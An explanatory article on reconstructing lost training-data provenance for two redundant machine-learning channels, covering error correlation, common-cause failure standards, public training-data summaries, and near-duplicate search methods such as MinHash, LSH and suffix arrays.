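# Reconstructing missing training-data provenance for two learned channels

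## Two learned channels and the missing record of their training data

Training-data provenance is the history of the examples used to train a machine-learning model: where each example came from, what processing it went through, and which model it was used to train. Reconstructing provenance means inferring that history from surviving files or from the model itself when the original records are gone. Safety engineers often build a safety function from two components that do the same job in parallel, so that one can fail without causing an accident. Relying on this arrangement requires assurance that the two will not fail together. When both components are trained models, that assurance usually rests partly on a claim that their developers trained them on different data, and someone must be able to show that the claim is true.

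Each of the parallel components is a channel, meaning a trained model together with its inputs and outputs. A channel's corpus is all the images, texts or recordings, with their labels, that developers used to train the model.

### Why engineers want two channels

A second channel may catch what the first one misses, and it can also reduce the testing needed to demonstrate a low failure rate. In *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated…*, Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021) derive a rule for the number of trials needed to show with 95% confidence that a failure probability lies below some value. If no failures occur, the number is about three divided by that value. Showing that a vehicle misses fewer than one pedestrian in a million therefore takes about three million encounters with no misses. Showing that one channel misses fewer than one in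 a thousand takes about 3,000, or 3,700 after a correction for making the claim about two channels at once. If the channels fail independently, their failure probabilities multiply, so two tests of this size can support the one-in-a-million claim without the impractical number of encounters needed to test it directly.

Carmakers reason this way. In *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025) describe the safety framework behind BMW's first Level 3 system, which drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h while the driver looks elsewhere. In one of their examples, a car has three sensors and brakes when at least two of them detect a pedestrian. Over 1,000 encounters, the sensors missed zero, one and two pedestrians. Assuming the sensors fail independently, they calculate that the voting arrangement fails about 1.1 times in 100,000. Testing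 the whole system as a black box would take about 100,000 successful stops to reach the same estimate, a hundred times as many encounters. They warn that the numbers in their examples are simplified, but testing the sensors individually does reduce the testing needed if their failures are independent.

In that example, physics justifies the assumption, because a camera, a laser scanner (lidar) and a radar sense the world differently. For the neural networks that process the sensor data, Werling and colleagues add the measure of training the channels on "independent datasets collected in the field" to make simultaneous failures less likely.

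"Independent" has two meanings here that are easy to confuse. Two channels are statistically independent if the probability that both fail equals the product of their separate failure probabilities. They are independently developed if different people built them from different material. People cite independent development as evidence of statistical independence. The strength of that evidence is uncertain, since networks with separate training data can still fail on the same inputs, but without it the statistical claim has very little support.

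### Two pedestrian detectors

An invented vehicle has two pedestrian detectors, channel A and channel B. The vehicle brakes if either one detects a pedestrian, so it fails to react only when both miss. (This also causes more false alarms, which is one reason real designs often use voting instead.) Each channel misses 1 pedestrian in 1,000. The manufacturer trained channel A itself on one million labelled images and has full records of them. It bought channel B from a supplier that has since lost its data records. The manufacturer wants to claim that the vehicle misses one pedestrian in a million.

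Whether it may do so depends on the error correlation, written ρ: the correlation between the events "channel A is wrong" and "channel B is wrong" on the same input. Gottschalk and colleagues give the derivation, which is short. The probability that both channels fail equals the product of their separate failure probabilities plus the covariance of the two failure events. The covariance is ρ times the two standard deviations, and an event with probability p has standard deviation √(p(1 − p)). If both channels have the same failure probability p, then

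P(both fail) = p² + ρp(1 − p) ≈ ρp + p²

where the approximation holds because p is small and 1 − p is nearly 1. With p = 0.001 the formula gives:

| Error correlation ρ | Both channels miss, per million pedestrians | Chance that B misses a pedestrian whom A has missed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.1% |
| 0.01 | about 11 | about 1.1% |
| 0.1 | about 101 | about 10% |

A correlation of 0.01, which most statisticians would consider negligible, here makes the vehicle eleven times as likely to miss a pedestrian as the manufacturer would like to claim. The term ρp is larger than p² whenever ρ exceeds p, so the safer the individual channels are, the smaller the correlation needed to undermine the argument. For the joint figure to stay within a factor of two of one in a million, ρ must be at most 0.001, and Gottschalk and colleagues remark that a correlation even as low as 0.01 is rarely found in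 nature.

In principle, the manufacturer could measure ρ by running both channels on the same pedestrians and counting failures. But according to the same paper, showing that ρ is as small as p takes about as many observations as testing the whole vehicle directly. For the invented detectors, that is roughly 2.7 million encounters, even if the true correlation is exactly zero, so using two channels no longer offers the saving in testing that made it attractive. Assessors therefore fall back on indirect evidence about what could make the channels fail together, which is why the training records matter so much to them.

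### From a shared image to a shared miss

A trained model has no written specification of what a pedestrian looks like. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) states that the data specify how such a component should function. For an object detector, the data are images on which people have drawn a box around each object and named its class. The report warns that a missing box, a badly placed box or a wrong class name can damage the detector's performance.

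One such image, hypothetical like the vehicle, shows a woman at dusk standing between two parked vans, with only her head and shoulders visible. The annotator overlooked her and drew no box. Training normally counts everything outside the boxes as background, so whenever the network proposes a box around her, the training procedure treats it as a mistake and adjusts the weights to make such proposals less likely. If the manufacturer's team and channel B's supplier both downloaded this image and its labels from a public dataset, both networks have received the same wrong correction. The two channels then have a common reason to miss someone who steps out from between two vans.

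Omissions like this are common. Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2025), in *From Label Error Detection to Correction*, had people recheck 1,497 images from KITTI, a widely used public dataset of street scenes. The original annotations for those images contained 896 pedestrians. The recheck excluded very small figures and regions that KITTI marks as unlabelled, but still found another 228 pedestrians with no box and 156 whose boxes were badly placed. In a larger follow-up, *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026) re-annotated KITTI and three other public datasets and found that missing boxes were the main label error in all four. Most of the missing objects are small, though. Across all of KITTI's classes, the number of missing boxes drops from 22,710 to 961 if one counts only objects at least 40 pixels high on which the annotators largely agreed,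 and badly placed boxes then outnumber missing ones.

One bad image in a million probably has no measurable effect. How much a network absorbs from wrong labels depends on its training. In *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks* (2026), small networks trained on deliberately corrupted labels still gave the correct label for most of the corrupted examples after five passes through the data. After 200 passes, they had memorised 96 to 98% of the wrong labels, and their accuracy on clean test data had fallen from its early peak.

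Those errors were artificial. Human errors tend to follow a pattern, which is worse because a network can learn the pattern and apply it to new images. *Robust Testing for Deep Learning using Human Label Noise* (2024) describes a tight group of deer photographs that annotators had often labelled as horses, and networks learned the wrong label. A road equivalent would be a labelling contractor whose staff habitually leave half-hidden people unlabelled. If that contractor worked on both corpora, channels A and B could both miss such people, even with no training images in common.

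An investigator who reports overlap, the share of one channel's training items that also occur in the other's, therefore has to say whether the items are files, scenes or sources, because two channels can have no files in common and still draw on all the same sources. A shared corpus is also not the only possible link between channels. *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* (2025) also lists the case in which developers adapt two models from one foundation model, a large general-purpose model that someone else has already trained, using different data for each.

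### Common causes in the safety standards

Functional safety, the branch of engineering that deals with electronic systems people's safety depends on, had a name for this long before neural networks. A common-cause failure is the failure of several channels through one shared cause. *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, by Rausand and Lundteigen, quotes the definition in IEC 61508, the general standard for such systems, which refers to events "causing concurrent failures of two or more separate channels". The vocabulary of ISO 26262, the version for road vehicles, in ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), distinguishes it from a cascading failure, in which one element's failure makes another fail. Both are dependent failures, so their joint probability is not simply the product of the individual probabilities. Semiconductor Engineering's *ISO 26262* describes dependent-failure analysis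 as the search for single events or causes that could defeat a required independence. This analysis matters because ISO 26262 lets designers divide a safety requirement between redundant elements, and develop each to a less stringent level, only if the elements are sufficiently independent. For hardware, engineers also quantify the problem with the beta factor, β, which is the fraction of a channel's failure rate that comes from causes it shares with the other channels. exida's *The Importance of Considering Common Cause with Redundant Systems* gives the ranges in IEC 61508 as 0.005 to 0.05 for programmable electronics and 0.01 to 0.1 for field equipment. For small β, the joint failure probability is about βp + p², which is the formula above with β in place of ρ.

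The standard does not supply a β for channels A and B. The draft of its next edition, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), presents the beta-factor method for quantifying hardware-related common-cause failures, with score sheets for sensors, logic subsystems and circuit boards. Two networks that learned from the same mislabelled photograph have, by contrast, a systematic fault, which is present from the end of training and appears whenever they encounter a pedestrian who triggers it. The IET's *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024) names the quality and completeness of data as a potentially significant source of systematic failures. It recommends extending configuration management (tracking the exact version of everything that went into a product) to data, so that engineers can trace it.

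### Records, and how they disappear

For channel A, the manufacturer has done what the IET recommends. As its training software ran, it recorded every image used, with the image's source, the edits made to it, and the version of the model that resulted. This is a contemporaneous record, meaning one made at the time as part of the process itself. For channel B, the manufacturer or anyone else can now produce at most reconstructed provenance, an account of the training data inferred afterwards from surviving files, the model or the model's behaviour. An assessor will normally trust a contemporaneous record more.

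Training-data records can be lost without any misconduct. When one company buys another for its product, it may take over the model and the code but let the storage account that held the image lists lapse, and the engineer who understood the folder names may leave. A supplier may deliver a finished detector with a test report but keep its data sources a trade secret; if the supplier later closes, there is nobody left to ask. Teams also delete intermediate files to save storage, and those files are often the informative ones. The raw video may survive for years after the team has lost the list of frames cut from it and the note of which frames were discarded as blurred. For data scraped from websites, the only record may be a list of web addresses, and the pages at those addresses change or disappear.

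The reliability of any test for shared data depends on its false positive rate, which is how often it detects sharing where there is none, and its power, which is how often it detects sharing that exists. Suppose a test checks whether channel B's supplier trained on a given image from channel A, with a false positive rate of 1% and a power of 50%. Run on all one million of A's images, the test flags about 10,000 even if the supplier used none of them. If the supplier used 20,000, the test flags about 10,000 of those and another 9,800 of the rest. An investigator who finds 10,000 "shared" images has therefore found what one would expect from two corpora with nothing in common. A negative result on a single image is also weak evidence that the supplier didn't use it, because the test misses half of the images the supplier did use.

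The two rates also depend on the question being asked. An error rate of 1% per image may be tolerable for estimating roughly how many images the channels share. But if the investigator wants to know whether they share any at all, and counts one flagged image out of a million as a yes, the false positive rate for that question is practically 100%.

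## Collecting what survives and choosing which comparison is possible

To reconstruct channel B's training data, an investigator starts by listing everything left over from the development of both channels: storage drives, backups, models, contracts and old e-mails. It helps to make read-only copies first, because ordinary copying and browsing can change file dates that may matter later. The surviving material determines which comparisons are possible.

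### Three situations

Sometimes both corpora survive but their lineage is lost, so nobody can say where the files came from or which of them went into which model. The investigator can compare the two collections directly by searching for exact or slightly altered copies, or by matching capture times and places. This is the best case, but a folder called "train_final" doesn't prove that the model ever saw its contents. The supplier may have thrown out half the images before training, or added others and deleted them afterwards. The investigator still has to tie each collection to its model, for instance through a training log that gives the number of images.

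The manufacturer of the two pedestrian detectors is worse off, because it has channel A's corpus but only the finished model for channel B. A's million images become the candidate set, the items that an investigator holds and tests for use in training, and the evidence has to come from how B's model responds to them. Leaving everything else unexamined does not matter if the question is whether B's supplier trained on A's images, since any image the two corpora share is in A's, but it is a serious limitation if the question is whether the supplier filmed the same streets or hired the same labelling contractor. Many of these tests also need the network's weights, or at least its confidence in each detection, so an investigator cannot run them on a sealed unit that returns only final bounding boxes.

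If only the two models survive, the investigator cannot calculate how much their training data overlapped, but can still look for signs that both descend from the same pretrained network, or compare their mistakes on fresh images. The investigator can also guess which public datasets both developers might have used (KITTI is an obvious candidate for a pedestrian detector) and test both models for them, although the errors of the two tests compound. If a test detects half of the images that a developer used, and its misses on the two models are unrelated, it detects a shared image in both models only a quarter of the time.

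Real cases are often mixed. A backup might hold a third of channel B's images, so that third can be compared directly, while the rest must be investigated through tests on the model.

### What counts as the same item

The investigator has to fix the unit of overlap before comparing anything, and the choice is wider than files, scenes and sources.

| Unit | Two items count as shared if | Evidence needed |
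|---|---|---|
| File | their bytes are identical | the files, or a list of their hashes |
| Scene | they show the same moment, perhaps cropped or re-encoded | the images |
| Recording drive | they come from the same trip by the same vehicle | capture times, vehicle identifiers |
| Street | they lie within a stated distance of each other | GPS positions |
| Source | they come from the same dataset, website or vendor | invoices, download scripts, folder names |
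| Labels | they carry the same annotations, or the same people drew them | annotation files, contracts |

In NAVSIM, a widely used benchmark built from real driving recordings in four cities, the overlap between training and test data depends greatly on the unit compared. The original version has about 85,000 training scenes and 12,000 test scenes, and no scene belongs to both sets, so the overlap by file is zero. But Poh, Rösch and Stiller (2026), in *Don't Test Where You Trained*, found that 89.6% of the test scenes lie within 4 metres of a training scene, because other drives had passed the same spot. When they redrew the sets by region, that figure fell to 0.2%. They cite earlier work that put the geographic overlap at about 85% for nuScenes and 54% for Argoverse 2, two other public driving datasets. According to *Localization Is All You Evaluate* (2023), this overlap occurs because the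 makers of such datasets divide them by time, which keeps each drive within one set but allows the same places to appear in both.

Networks do benefit from the shared streets. Poh and colleagues trained the same driving models on the old and the new division and scored them on 7,941 scenes that neither version had trained on. Without the geographic overlap, the three models with sensors lost between 3.4 and 6.1 points, while a model without sensors, which cannot recognise a place, lost 1.5. For one model, the gap between the two versions was 6.9 points where a training drive had passed and 0.7 elsewhere. An earlier group had removed Pittsburgh from the training data and found no drop, but their benchmark partly used re-rendered scenes. On the original recordings, the same experiment lowered two models' scores by about 11 points. These models plan a car's path, and pedestrian detectors may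 not memorise streets to the same degree. Still, if channel A had been trained on one of NAVSIM's two sets and channel B on the other, a report that they share no files would be true, but an assessor would probably take it to mean much more than it does.

The right unit of comparison depends on which common cause is the concern. For the woman between the parked vans, the unit is the label, because two teams that downloaded the same photograph but drew their own boxes do not share the missing box.

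The overlap figure also needs a stated denominator. If channel B's corpus held 50,000 images and 20,000 of them came from channel A's corpus of one million, the overlap would be 2% of A's corpus and 40% of B's.

### Indirect traces

Records such as file hashes can survive even when the images don't. A file hash is a short string computed from a file's bytes, and two files with the same hash are for practical purposes identical. Backup software often saves lists of hashes, so the manufacturer might be able to check its own million images against such a list without seeing any of channel B's images. Finding no match would be only weak evidence that the two sets of images don't overlap, because re-saving an image at a different quality changes its hash completely.

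Capture times and GPS positions, which many cameras write into the file, can show that two frames come from the same drive or street. File-system dates are weaker evidence because copying may reset them. Annotation exports, the files a labelling tool produces, list image names, boxes, class names and sometimes the annotator's account. Their quirks can identify a source. For example, KITTI's classes include "Person_sitting" and "DontCare", and a supplier is unlikely to have invented both independently.

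Invoices are the best evidence of a shared contractor, which no comparison of images would reveal. But a bill for labelling 200,000 images does not prove that any of them were used to train the model. Dated backups help rule some out, since an image that first appears on the disk after training ended was probably not used.

Former staff may remember things that no file records, such as a decision to start from somebody else's pretrained network, but their recollections need checking. Even a company with lawyers and surviving servers can give an account that people doubt. Law360's *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful* describes a copyright case in which Meta disclosed nine magazine issues, spread over 17 years, as training data. The judge told Meta's counsel that the likelihood of there being only nine "seems rather fanciful to me".

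### Research on reconstructing provenance

Computer scientists have worked on this problem for documents since at least 2009. *Provenance as data mining* (Deolalikar and Laffitte, 2009) combined file-system metadata with analysis of the files' contents. *Reconstructing Provenance* (Magliacane, 2012) addressed shared folders for which only standard file metadata are available, and *Automatic Metadata Annotation through Reconstructing Provenance* (Groth, Gil and Magliacane, 2012) proposed using reconstructed histories to fill in missing descriptions of datasets.

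Precision is the share of reconstructed links that are correct, and recall is the share of real links that the method finds. Data2Semantics' *Provenance Reconstruction* (2012) describes software that prepares the files, generates hypotheses about which derives from which, prunes them, and ranks the rest. On a Dropbox folder with its version history intact, the software reached an F-score (a combination of precision and recall) of 0.7. Such results were hard to compare because the field had no agreed way of evaluating methods and few datasets to try them on, as Magliacane and Groth complained in *Repurposing Benchmark Corpora for Reconstructing Provenance*.

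In one task of a public challenge in 2014, the organisers stripped the source lists from WikiNews articles and asked participants to match articles and sources again. De Nies, Mannens and Van de Walle (2016), in *Reconstructing Human-Generated Provenance Through Similarity-Based Clustering*, grouped texts with similar wording and took the oldest in each group as the source of the others. Their best precision was 27% and their best recall 16%. They then noticed that WikiNews works the other way round, with one new article drawing on several older ones. After they reversed the rule, precision rose to 86% and recall to 59%, but recall dropped to 33% when they made the similarity threshold one step stricter. On a different news archive, their original rule had achieved 68.2% precision and 73% recall. They also quote a rival method's precision and recall, which were 77% and 47% for histories that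 people had written down, and 78% and 68% for histories that software had recorded, but they warn that the figures are not fully comparable.

These results are for text, and the conditions were helpful because De Nies and colleagues extracted the articles from their web pages by hand. I don't expect image folders to be easier.

The more serious problem is that De Nies and colleagues could spot their wrong assumption only because they had the true answers. The manufacturer has none for channel B, and both versions of the rule would produce a plausible-looking history. It can partly get around this by first running its chosen method on channel A, where it knows the real history and can measure precision and recall. Recall deserves more attention than precision, because every source the method misses is a possible common cause that nobody will examine.

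### Tokenizers and the training mix

Some pairs of channels are language models, such as two filters that each check a chatbot's answers for dangerous instructions. A language model comes with a tokenizer, which cuts text into chunks called tokens. Developers usually build the tokenizer by running byte-pair encoding on a large sample of text. This procedure starts from single bytes, finds the most frequent neighbouring pair in the sample, merges it into a new token, and repeats this tens of thousands of times. The result includes a merge list, which records the merges in order.

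Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Data Mixture Inference*, realised that this order constrains what was in the sample. Take an invented tokenizer built from English and Python code, with an unknown share α of English. In every thousand bytes, suppose that "th" occurs 30 times in English and 5 times in Python, while a double space occurs 2 times in English and 40 times in Python. If "th" comes first in the merge list, it must have been the more frequent pair:

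30α + 5(1 − α) ≥ 2α + 40(1 − α), so α ≥ 0.56

Suppose the double space comes second, ahead of "in", which occurs 20 times in English and 10 times in Python. Then

2α + 40(1 − α) ≥ 20α + 10(1 − α), so α ≤ 0.625

Two merges have narrowed English's share to between 56% and 62.5%. The real method collects such inequalities for thousands of merges and many categories. The investigator has only samples of each category, not the original text, so the inequalities may contradict one another. A linear program therefore finds the proportions that violate them least.

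In tests on tokenizers with known mixtures, the typical error was about 0.02 percentage points for five languages and 1.3 points for five kinds of source, such as books and web pages. Accuracy depends on having suitable samples. For mixtures of ten languages, using Wikipedia text to analyse tokenizers built from web text raised the error from about 0.015 points to 1.7.

The method has three weaknesses as a test for shared data. First, developers may build the tokenizer from different text than the model. Hayase and colleagues estimate that books made up 23.1% of the sample for Meta's first Llama tokenizer, whereas Meta reported 4.5% for the model, and they suspect that Meta used a different mix for the tokenizer. However, *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models* (2025) lists the model's own pretraining data as the tokenizer's source. Second, developers copy tokenizers.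 The first 100,000 merges in Llama 3's tokenizer come from GPT-3.5's, so that overlap is no evidence of whether the two models share training data. Third, a supplier can withhold the merge list, because a model can run without it, as *Train It and Forget It* (2025) argues.

Even a perfect estimate would give only proportions, which *Can Released LLM Vocabularies Support Token-Level Estimation of Hidden Corpora?* (2026) calls coarse-grained. Two models with 60% code each might share all of that code or none of it. In *Tokenizer Tokens Tell Training Tales*, Jain, Upman and Gowda (2026) use a newer approach that tests whether a particular dataset was in the tokenizer's sample, which is closer to what an assessor wants to know. A string becomes a token only if it occurs often enough in that sample, so the strongest evidence comes from tokens that are rare in ordinary text but common in the suspected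 dataset.

### Public training-data summaries

Two recent laws require some developers to publish information about their training data. The EU's AI Act has applied to providers of general-purpose AI models since August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) requires these providers to name each public dataset that exceeds 3% of the public data of its type. For a model trained on 10 trillion tokens from public datasets, a dataset of 299 billion tokens could therefore go unnamed. Providers must also list the top 10% of the web domains they crawled, ranked by amount of content, but they need not disclose individual works or the exact mix. Providers of models from before August 2025 may omit information that no longer exists, if they state and justify the gaps.

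The summaries omit some of the information requested in the template. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) names only one dataset, Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. It gives the size of the text corpus as "more than 10 trillion tokens" and uses descriptions such as legal and government resources instead of domain names. In August 2026, AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reported that most providers mention Common Crawl without giving the version, and that none had listed the websites they crawled.

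The AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin grades summaries with 242 questions that Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) developed in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*. By early December 2026, its *GPAI Training Transparency* listed 80 summaries and another 46 models that lacked one. Of the 64 summaries the lab had graded, 15 earned a B or better for transparency, none of them from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic or Meta. More detail is clearly possible, since the lab's *Overview of Quality Assessment Findings* gives Apertus, an open Swiss model, 100 out of 100 for the usefulness of what it discloses about public datasets, compared with 7 for GPT-6 Astra.

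California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, is less demanding. It requires a "high-level summary" covering twelve topics, according to Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026). OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* consists of five short paragraphs and names no dataset. The developer xAI is challenging the law. An appeals court heard the case on November 18 and had not published a decision ten days later, according to Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026).

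Neither law helps with the pedestrian detectors, because the EU rule covers general-purpose models and AB 2013 covers only generative AI (Jones Day, *California Bill Will Require Disclosures About Data Used in Training AI Models*, 2025). For two channels built on large language models, the summaries can sometimes confirm a shared source but are too vague to exclude one. Their most useful entries are about other models. The EU template requires providers to name any general-purpose model on the EU market that they modified to make their own or used to generate synthetic training data. OpenAI states that GPT-6 Astra is not a fine-tuned version of an earlier model, but that GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 produced some of its training data. If the other channel's summary names the same three models, the assessor has found a link that a search for shared files could easily miss.

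## Searching two corpora for exact and near-duplicate items

If a backup of all of channel B's training data turned up, the manufacturer could search it for items that also occur in channel A's. The tools come from deduplication, the removal of repeated items from a corpus, which developers of large models commonly do before training. Their usual settings suit deduplication better than this search, because a few missed duplicates waste some computing time, while missed shared items may lead an assessor to accept two channels that fail together. Researchers developed most of these methods for text, so the training documents of two chatbot filters make an easier first example than pedestrian images.

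### Exact copies

Comparing file hashes takes the least computation. The investigator computes a hash for every file in both corpora, stores corpus B's hashes in a table and looks up each of corpus A's. The work grows only in proportion to the number of files. But a single extra space changes a hash, so it helps to normalise the items first, for example by converting text to lower case and removing punctuation and repeated spaces. For images, hashing the decoded pixels instead of the file ignores differences in metadata.

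Exact matching can still miss most copies. *RefinedGAW* (Idahl, Astappiev and colleagues, 2026) searched three other collections of German text for 122 million documents from German academic websites. After normalisation, about 1.1% of the web pages and 0.14% of the PDFs had an exact match, while a search for near-copies returned possible matches for 5.2% and 9.3%. Some of these were false matches, but the gap for PDFs is so wide that exact matching almost certainly missed most of the copies, probably because different programs extract slightly different text from the same file. Another check that takes little computation is to compare web addresses. Among the German PDFs, 16.9% had an address that also occurs in the main PDF collection, slightly more than the 15.6% for which the text search found a possible match there.

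### Shingles, Jaccard similarity and containment

To find near-copies, an investigator needs a number for how alike two documents are. Broder (1997), in *On the resemblance and containment of documents*, proposed cutting each document into overlapping runs of words, known as shingles. With five words per shingle, "a woman stood between two vans" contains two: "a woman stood between two" and "woman stood between two vans". If S and T are the sets of distinct shingles in two documents, then

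Jaccard similarity = |S ∩ T| / |S ∪ T|

containment of S in T = |S ∩ T| / |S|

The resemblance of two documents is the share of all their shingles that occur in both. The containment of one document in another is the share of the first document's shingles that also occur in the other document.

Changing one word alters every shingle that includes it, so small edits lower the similarity quickly. A document of 104 words has 100 five-word shingles. Replacing one word in the middle changes five of them, so the two versions share 95 of the 105 shingles that occur in either, a similarity of 0.90. Replacing five words that are well apart leaves 75 out of 125, or 0.60. Replacing ten leaves 50 out of 150, or 0.33, though a human reader would still recognise the copy at once.

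Containment matters when one document is much longer than the other. If the same 104 words appear unchanged inside a document with 1,000 shingles, the Jaccard similarity is only 0.10, although the containment is 1. Kocur (2026), in *Wieszcz-XIX*, encountered this problem while preparing a corpus of Polish texts from 1800 to 1918. Kocur first removed near-duplicates with a Jaccard similarity of at least 0.8 and set aside 2,944 documents for testing. In 51 of these, at least 90% of the shingles also occurred in the training documents. The overlap came from newspaper issues that a library had catalogued twice, with similarities of about 0.75, and from two libraries' scans of the same book. Kocur then moved 180 test documents back to the training set, so that no remaining test document had half or more of its shingles there.

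### MinHash signatures and banding

Comparing full sets of shingles is slow, so MinHash replaces each set with a short signature. A hash function assigns each possible shingle an effectively random number, and the investigator keeps only the smallest number for each document. Each shingle in the combined set from two documents is equally likely to have the smallest number, and the documents have the same minimum exactly when the shingle with that number occurs in both. The probability of this is the number of shared shingles divided by the number in the combined set, which is the Jaccard similarity, s.

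Repeating this with 100 different hash functions gives a signature of 100 numbers, and the fraction of positions where two signatures agree estimates s. At s = 0.8, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100) = 0.04.

That makes each comparison fast, but there are still too many of them. Comparing two corpora of a million documents each means checking a trillion pairs, which would take eleven and a half days at a microsecond per pair. Locality-sensitive hashing (LSH) avoids most of these comparisons. The investigator divides each signature into b bands of r numbers, or rows, and compares two documents only if they agree on every number in at least one band. A lookup table for each band finds these candidate pairs without going through the others.

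The textbook chapter *Finding Similar Items*, by Leskovec, Rajaraman and Ullman, derives the chance that a pair becomes a candidate. Two signatures agree on any one number with probability s, so they agree on a whole band with probability s^r. They differ somewhere in that band with probability 1 − s^r, and somewhere in every band with probability (1 − s^r)^b. The chance that at least one band matches is therefore

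P(candidate) = 1 − (1 − s^r)^b

Take 20 bands of 5 rows and a pair with s = 0.8. Then s^5 is about 0.328, so any one band fails to match with probability 0.672. All 20 fail with probability 0.672^20, or about 0.00035, and the search detects the pair with probability 0.9996. Other similarities and settings give:

| Jaccard similarity | 20 bands of 5 | 14 bands of 8 | 40 bands of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
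| 0.8 | 0.9996 | 0.92 | over 0.9999 |
| 0.6 | 0.80 | 0.21 | 0.9999 |
| 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.05 | 0.995 |
| 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.001 | 0.67 |
| 0.1 | 0.0002 | under 0.0001 | 0.04 |

With 20 bands of 5, the search is almost certain to detect the 104-word document after one changed word. The chance falls to 80% after five changes and 8% after ten. If the longer document contains the 104-word document unchanged, the chance is 1 in 5,000. The search can therefore easily miss an edited copy, even if nobody was trying to hide anything. For example, a privacy script that replaces every name and number with a placeholder could change one word in ten.

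### Settings for cleaning and for independence

Developers often use a setting of 14 bands of 8 to clean training data. Idahl and colleagues used it, as did *Mix, MinHash, and Match* (2025), which removes near-duplicates across several multilingual corpora at once. The setting detects only one in twenty pairs at a similarity of 0.5, which is sensible for cleaning because a developer who deletes a document by mistake loses training data.

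In an independence search, missing a pair is worse than raising a false alarm, because a false alarm can be checked but nobody ever examines a missed pair. *Finding Similar Items* advises a lower threshold when misses matter. Using 40 bands of 3 rows would detect 99.5% of pairs at a similarity of 0.5, but it would also return more candidates. If a trillion unrelated pairs each had a similarity of 0.01, this setting would return about 40 million of them, compared with about 2,000 for 20 bands of 5 rows. The lower threshold is usually still worthwhile, because a computer can calculate the true similarity of 40 million pairs and discard the false matches.

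That calculation should come before any reported overlap. When Idahl and colleagues checked samples of their inexact candidates, only 19% to 67% reached a similarity of 0.8, depending on which corpora they compared. They call their rates an "operational screen" rather than an upper bound because the search also misses some real near-copies.

Whether a MinHash result is good depends on the purpose of the search. In *Improve MinhashLSH for Deduplication on Large Scale Dataset*, Huang (2025) describes a test set of 1,500 documents built at the Japanese company Preferred Networks. A language model wrote the originals, and Huang added copies, some with deletions or modifications. At a threshold of 0.8, 99.7% of the duplicates that MinHash reported were real, but it found only 54% of the planted duplicates. In a further test on similarities from 0.3 to 0.9, it returned no candidates. Huang counts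 this as robustness because there were no false positives, but it would be a failure for anyone checking whether two suppliers had used the same documents.

Large developers also skip comparisons to save time. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI, describes splitting 12.7 billion documents into 32 parts and running MinHash on each part separately. If the split is random, two near-copies have only a 1 in 32 chance of landing in the same part. An investigator can split the corpora too, but then has to compare every part of A's corpus with every part of B's.

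### Shared passages and suffix arrays

Two documents can share a passage and little else, for instance when articles quote the same paragraph from a news agency. A suffix array can find such passages. It lists every position in a text, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there. For "banana", the sorted endings are "a", "ana", "anana", "banana", "na" and "nana", which start at positions 6, 4, 2, 1, 5 and 3. Endings that begin with the same repeated string are grouped together, as "ana" and "anana" are here.

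To compare two corpora, the investigator joins all the documents into one long text, with a marker between documents, and builds the array. If two neighbouring entries in the array come from different corpora and begin with the same tokens, for example the same 50, they point to a shared passage. Every shared passage of that length produces at least one such pair, so unlike LSH, the search doesn't depend on chance. But a single change interrupts the match, so a 90-token passage with a different token in the middle would go undetected.

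Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, applied suffix arrays and MinHash to four English datasets that were standard at the time. They searched within each training set, and also between the training set and the validation set, which developers hold back to measure a model's progress and which should therefore contain nothing from training. MinHash gave these figures:

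| Dataset | Training items with a near-copy in the training set | Validation items with a near-copy in the training set |
|---|---|---|
| C4 (web pages) | 3.0% | 4.6% |
| RealNews (news articles) | 13.6% | 14.4% |
| LM1B (sentences from news) | 4.9% | 4.9% |
| Wiki-40B (Wikipedia) | 0.4% | 0.7% |

Sets that were meant to be separate overlapped by up to 14%, even though C4 and RealNews had already been through deduplication. RealNews was deduplicated by hashing the first 100 characters of each article. This misses copies of the same agency report that have different openings on different sites, and Lee and colleagues found many such cases. In C4, one 61-word sentence about wedding design occurs 61,036 times in the training set and 61 times in the validation set.

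These percentages are probably lower than a search meant to test independence would find. Lee and colleagues used 450 bands of 20 rows, which detects about one pair in 2,300 at a similarity of 0.5, and then discarded candidates that differed too much word by word. Searching the same data with suffix arrays gave different results. In RealNews, 19.4% of the training tokens were in a repeated passage of at least 50 tokens. In LM1B the figure was 0.76%, because nine in ten of its sentences are shorter than that.

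### Large corpora and leftover indexes

LSH lookup tables become unwieldy for very large corpora. *LSHBloom* (Khan, Underwood and colleagues, 2024) replaces them with one Bloom filter per band. A Bloom filter is a long row of bits that all start at zero. To add an item, a program computes several hashes of it and sets the bits at those positions to one. To check an item, it tests whether all the bits at that item's positions are one. An item that was added always passes this test, but one that wasn't can also pass if other items have set the same bits. If each of b filters gives a false positive with probability p, the extra false positive rate is 1 − (1 − p)^b, which longer filters can make as small as the user likes.

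On 39 million academic papers, LSHBloom took three hours and used 11 GB of disk space, while ordinary MinHash with LSH took over 37 hours and used more than 200 GB. The two were almost equally accurate, with F-scores within 1% of each other. Even after tuning, both missed 10 to 30% of the copies (a recall of 0.7 to 0.9) in test collections where Khan and colleagues had planted truncated articles and text extracted from the same article by different programs. The similarity threshold that worked best in tuning was 0.5, well below the 0.8 that developers often use.

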